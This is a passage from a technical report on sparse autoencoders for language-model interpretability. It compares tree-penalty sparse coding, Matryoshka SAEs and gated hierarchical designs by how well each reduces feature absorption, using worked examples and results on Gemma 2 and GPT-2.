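where $f_{g_j}$ lists the values in the group and $\omega_j$ is a positive weight. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ can be Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squares) or the maximum norm (the largest absolute value). Penalties of this kind tend to set whole groups to zero. Setting the parent's group to zero removes the parent and all its descendants, while setting a child's group to zero leaves the parent in place.

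For text, each input is a document's list of word frequencies and each direction is a topic. Jenatton and colleagues used the maximum norm to fit a tree of 13 topics to 1,714 NIPS papers from 1988 to 1999, with a vocabulary of 8,274 words. Stopwords collected at the root, and the topics below covered areas such as neuroscience, optimisation and learning theory. The evidence is a printed tree with five words per topic, similar to that for hLDA. Unlike hLDA, their method fixed the shape of the tree in advance and let a document use several branches. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) notes that probabilistic models such as hLDA can produce hierarchical dictionaries of the same kind.

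They also tested whether the topics helped a classifier tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a religion newsgroup. Sparse coding did better than LDA. Adding the tree made the topics easier to interpret but left accuracy about the same. A classifier that used all 13,312 words instead of topics was the most accurate, at 90.9 percent.

### What the tree penalty does to absorption

An example worked out for this report shows how the penalty affects absorption. Suppose an input contains one unit each of a parent feature and a child feature, whose directions are orthogonal. The parent latent's decoder direction is the parent feature's direction. The child latent's decoder direction has length 1 and may include some of the parent feature's direction. The penalty uses two groups of latents, {parent, child} and {child}, each with weight 1.

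If the child latent supplies a share $\delta$ of the parent's content, the parent latent needs a value of $1-\delta$ and the child latent a value of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the penalties differ:

| Share of parent's content in the child latent | L1 penalty | Tree penalty, Euclidean norm | Tree penalty, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
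| 31% | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| 50% | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| 100% | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The L1 penalty is lowest under full absorption, whereas both tree penalties are highest there because they count the child's value in two groups. With the Euclidean norm, however, the tree penalty is lowest when the child latent absorbs about 31 percent of the parent's content. Raising the weight on the child's group reduces this share but not to zero, because when the absorbed share $\delta$ is small, the norm of the parent's group falls in proportion to $\delta$, while the child latent's value grows only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

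With the maximum norm, the penalty is lowest when the two features have separate latents. Once the child latent has a value of 1, the parent latent can take any value up to 1 without adding to the penalty, so weakening it doesn't help. This protection depends on the parent feature being no stronger than the child. If the input contains two units of the parent feature, the penalty is 3.00 with separate latents but falls to 2.50 if the child latent supplies 0.75 of those units.

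The ancestor rule doesn't forbid partial absorption either, since both latents are active. Jenatton and colleagues point out that the rule can also fail when values must be non-negative. Suppose a child latent always supplies 0.31 units of the parent feature, and an input contains only 0.20. The parent latent would need a negative value to correct the excess, so it stays at zero while the child is active.

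The tree penalty works better for topics because each topic's probabilities add up to one. If a child topic takes over a share $\delta$ of the root's words, its value rises from 1 to $1+\delta$, and the root's value falls to $1-\delta$. The L1 penalty stays at 2 for any $\delta$. With either norm, the tree penalty rises as soon as the child takes over any words, and it reaches 4 when the child has taken them all. So in this case, the tree penalty clearly favors keeping shared words at the root of a topic model, even though it leaves some absorption in an SAE.

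### Requiring the first latents to work alone

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, leave the latents as a flat list but change the reconstruction loss. They choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full number of latents. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} f_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert^2 .$$

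An auxiliary loss discourages latents from going unused. The early latents work best when they represent content useful for many inputs, because these few directions have to cover all the inputs.

A small example with one latent at the first level and two at the second shows the effect on absorption. Suppose the input contains a parent and a child, each with strength 1. If the first latent fires for the parent, the first level misses only the child and has a squared error of 1. If the first latent does not fire because the child latent has absorbed the parent, the first level misses both features and has a squared error of 2. A standard SAE has no loss term for this difference because it measures reconstruction error only on the full output, which is exact in both cases.

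Partial absorption adds less error than full absorption. If the child latent supplies a share $\delta$ of the parent, the error at the first level is $1+\delta^2$, so absorbing a tenth of the parent adds only 0.01. Under an L1 penalty, that could still lower the total loss. In their main language-model experiments, Bussmann and colleagues limit the number of active latents instead, so partial absorption has no sparsity benefit, as with OrtSAE.

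The first test used artificial data with a tree of 20 features in a 20-dimensional space, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. The standard SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children were present, but the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched the true features, apart from small overlaps. In a small model trained on children's stories, the Matryoshka SAE had a general latent for female words that still fired on "Lily", while a standard SAE's latent had stopped firing on that name.

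For Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12, using five levels, the smallest of which had 2,048 latents. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Korznikov and colleagues' results for layer 20, in the previous section, showed a similarly large reduction. Reconstruction errors from either SAE degraded the language model's predictions about equally, at least when many latents were active. Training with five levels took about 50 percent longer. The method has since been used beyond small experiments. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, as trained with a Matryoshka loss.

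Bussmann and colleagues also varied the strength of the pressure on the early latents. When they gave the smaller levels less weight, or used three levels instead of five, absorption got worse and the language model's predictions were damaged less. Using ten levels reduced absorption slightly but damaged the predictions more. This pattern supports the explanation that the smaller levels prevent absorption.

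The protection applies only between levels, though. The last level adds 34,816 latents, and every loss that includes one of them includes all of them. If a parent and its child are both in this group, the loss does no more to keep the parent latent firing than it would in a standard SAE. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which would separate more pairs, but this did about as well as fixed sizes or slightly worse on their tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the ordering also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

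### When the reserved latent takes on its children's content

The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which also pushes them to include some of their children's content. This is called feature hedging, and it is worst in narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect very narrow SAEs. Hedging was most severe at 4,096 latents or fewer, and the smallest level in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment is half that size.

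In the earlier example of a single latent, the best direction had about 0.24 units of child for each unit of parent. Another calculation for this report adds a second latent for the child, as in a two-level Matryoshka SAE with no sparsity penalty. The second latent can complete the reconstruction when both features are present, but it can't subtract the unwanted child content when the parent occurs alone, because its value can't be negative. If both levels have equal weight, the best first latent has about 0.12 units of child per unit of parent. Doubling the weight of the full reconstruction reduces this to about 0.08.

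The second level therefore reduces hedging without removing it, and giving that level more weight weakens the pressure against absorption. Chanin and colleagues report that adjusting the weights of the levels can make the latents cleaner, though both hedging and absorption remain. Bussmann and colleagues found that equal weights did better on the absorption measure, but that measure doesn't test whether the parent's decoder direction contains child content.

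A reserved parent latent might also make it easier to lose the children altogether. Zhang and colleagues consider a Matryoshka SAE whose first latent represents what a family of features has in common, while the other latents represent only the differences between the children. By a heuristic argument, the SAE keeps a latent for a difference only if the penalty per active latent is below $\alpha^2$, the squared size of the difference. For two active children with $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, this lowers the threshold for parent absorption from 0.50 to 0.25. At a penalty of 0.40, the SAE would drop differences it would otherwise keep. Zhang and colleagues also found a lower threshold in synthetic tests, but the argument depends on the first latent matching the shared direction.

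### Letting a child fire only with its parent

Some newer SAEs build the ancestor rule into the network. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a top-level SAE in which each latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent is active and keeps only its strongest sublatent. The representation of a corgi is then the "dog" direction plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

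This gate guarantees that the parent fires, but the parent could fire very weakly while the sublatent supplies most of the "dog" content. Muchane and colleagues discourage this with a second reconstruction loss that uses only the top-level latents. Its weight is only 0.1, so it constrains them less than the equally weighted levels of a Matryoshka SAE would. The gate also does not stop one top-level latent from absorbing another. If "corgi" has its own top-level latent, that latent can fire without the "dog" latent.

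The model was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It had less absorption on the first-letter test than a standard TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, and its absorption grew more slowly as the SAE got wider. Reconstruction also improved. However, the training also penalised overlap between the encoder and decoder directions of different top-level latents. A similar penalty in OrtSAE reduced absorption without any hierarchy, so the gate may not be responsible for all of the reduction here.

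Tree SAE, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2026, also lets a latent fire only if its parent does, but it can have more than two layers. Each layer must improve on the reconstruction from the layers above it, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The tree changes during training, as the algorithm periodically takes child latents that have stopped firing and moves them to parents that are active often or reconstruct badly.

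In GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE had similar absorption, and both had clearly less than a TopK SAE. Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than either. With about 6,000 latents, it also had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE. Its main drawback is that many of its latents never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid gate.

They also found that two latents can satisfy the rule without being a real parent and child. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning" was active whenever another latent fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent had only low values on those words, and its direction had little in common with theirs. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. More pairs met both conditions in Tree SAE than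 in the other designs, though some pairs in its tree still failed.

### Parents that fire too weakly

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on image data. They measured both whether a parent fires with its child and how strongly. They call absorption "hard" when the parent doesn't fire, and "soft" when it fires more weakly as the child gets stronger. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption, but soft absorption remained.

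Muchane and colleagues' design had the same problem. Its parents always fired when their children did, as the gate requires, but their strengths were poorly correlated. The children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning, unlike the text examples Muchane and colleagues show, such as a "marriage" latent with sublatents for divorce and engagement. The difference could come from the kind of data, or from measuring the whole hierarchy instead of selected examples.

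The evidence for soft absorption is weaker than the evidence for hard absorption. Grandien and colleagues expect a parent's strength to rise with its children's, but if the two vary independently in the underlying model, even a perfect SAE would show no correlation. For every design except Muchane and colleagues', Grandien and colleagues also had to identify parents and children from how often latents fired together. This method would miss a fully absorbed pair, because its two latents never fire together.

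These designs reserve a place for the parent in different senses:

| Design | Must the parent be active when the child is? | What discourages the child from supplying the parent's content? |
|---|---|---|
| hLDA | No, but the root is on every path | The priors, for some settings |
| Hierarchical sparse coding | Usually, because of the penalty | The tree penalty, depending on the norm |
| Matryoshka SAE | No | Reconstruction at the smaller levels |
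| Muchane and colleagues' SAE | Yes, for its own sublatents | A top-level reconstruction loss with a low weight |
| Tree SAE | Yes, for its assigned children | Reconstruction at every layer |

Only the gated SAEs guarantee the parent a role, because a gated child can't fire without its parent. In one respect this is a stronger guarantee than hLDA's, since an hLDA document can have no words from the root, as in the earlier example where a low $\alpha$ made separate copies of "the" more probable. In a Matryoshka SAE, an early latent can fail to fire, but this increases the loss. Hierarchical sparse coding likewise relies on a penalty.

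Yet most of the reduction in absorption seems to come from the reconstruction losses, which make general latents reconstruct the input without their children, rather than from the gate's guarantee. Tree SAE has both a gate and a reconstruction loss at every layer, while a Matryoshka SAE has only the losses, and the two had similar absorption in GPT-2 Small at the main dictionary size. Training Tree SAE with its gate but without the losses for the upper layers would test this explanation.
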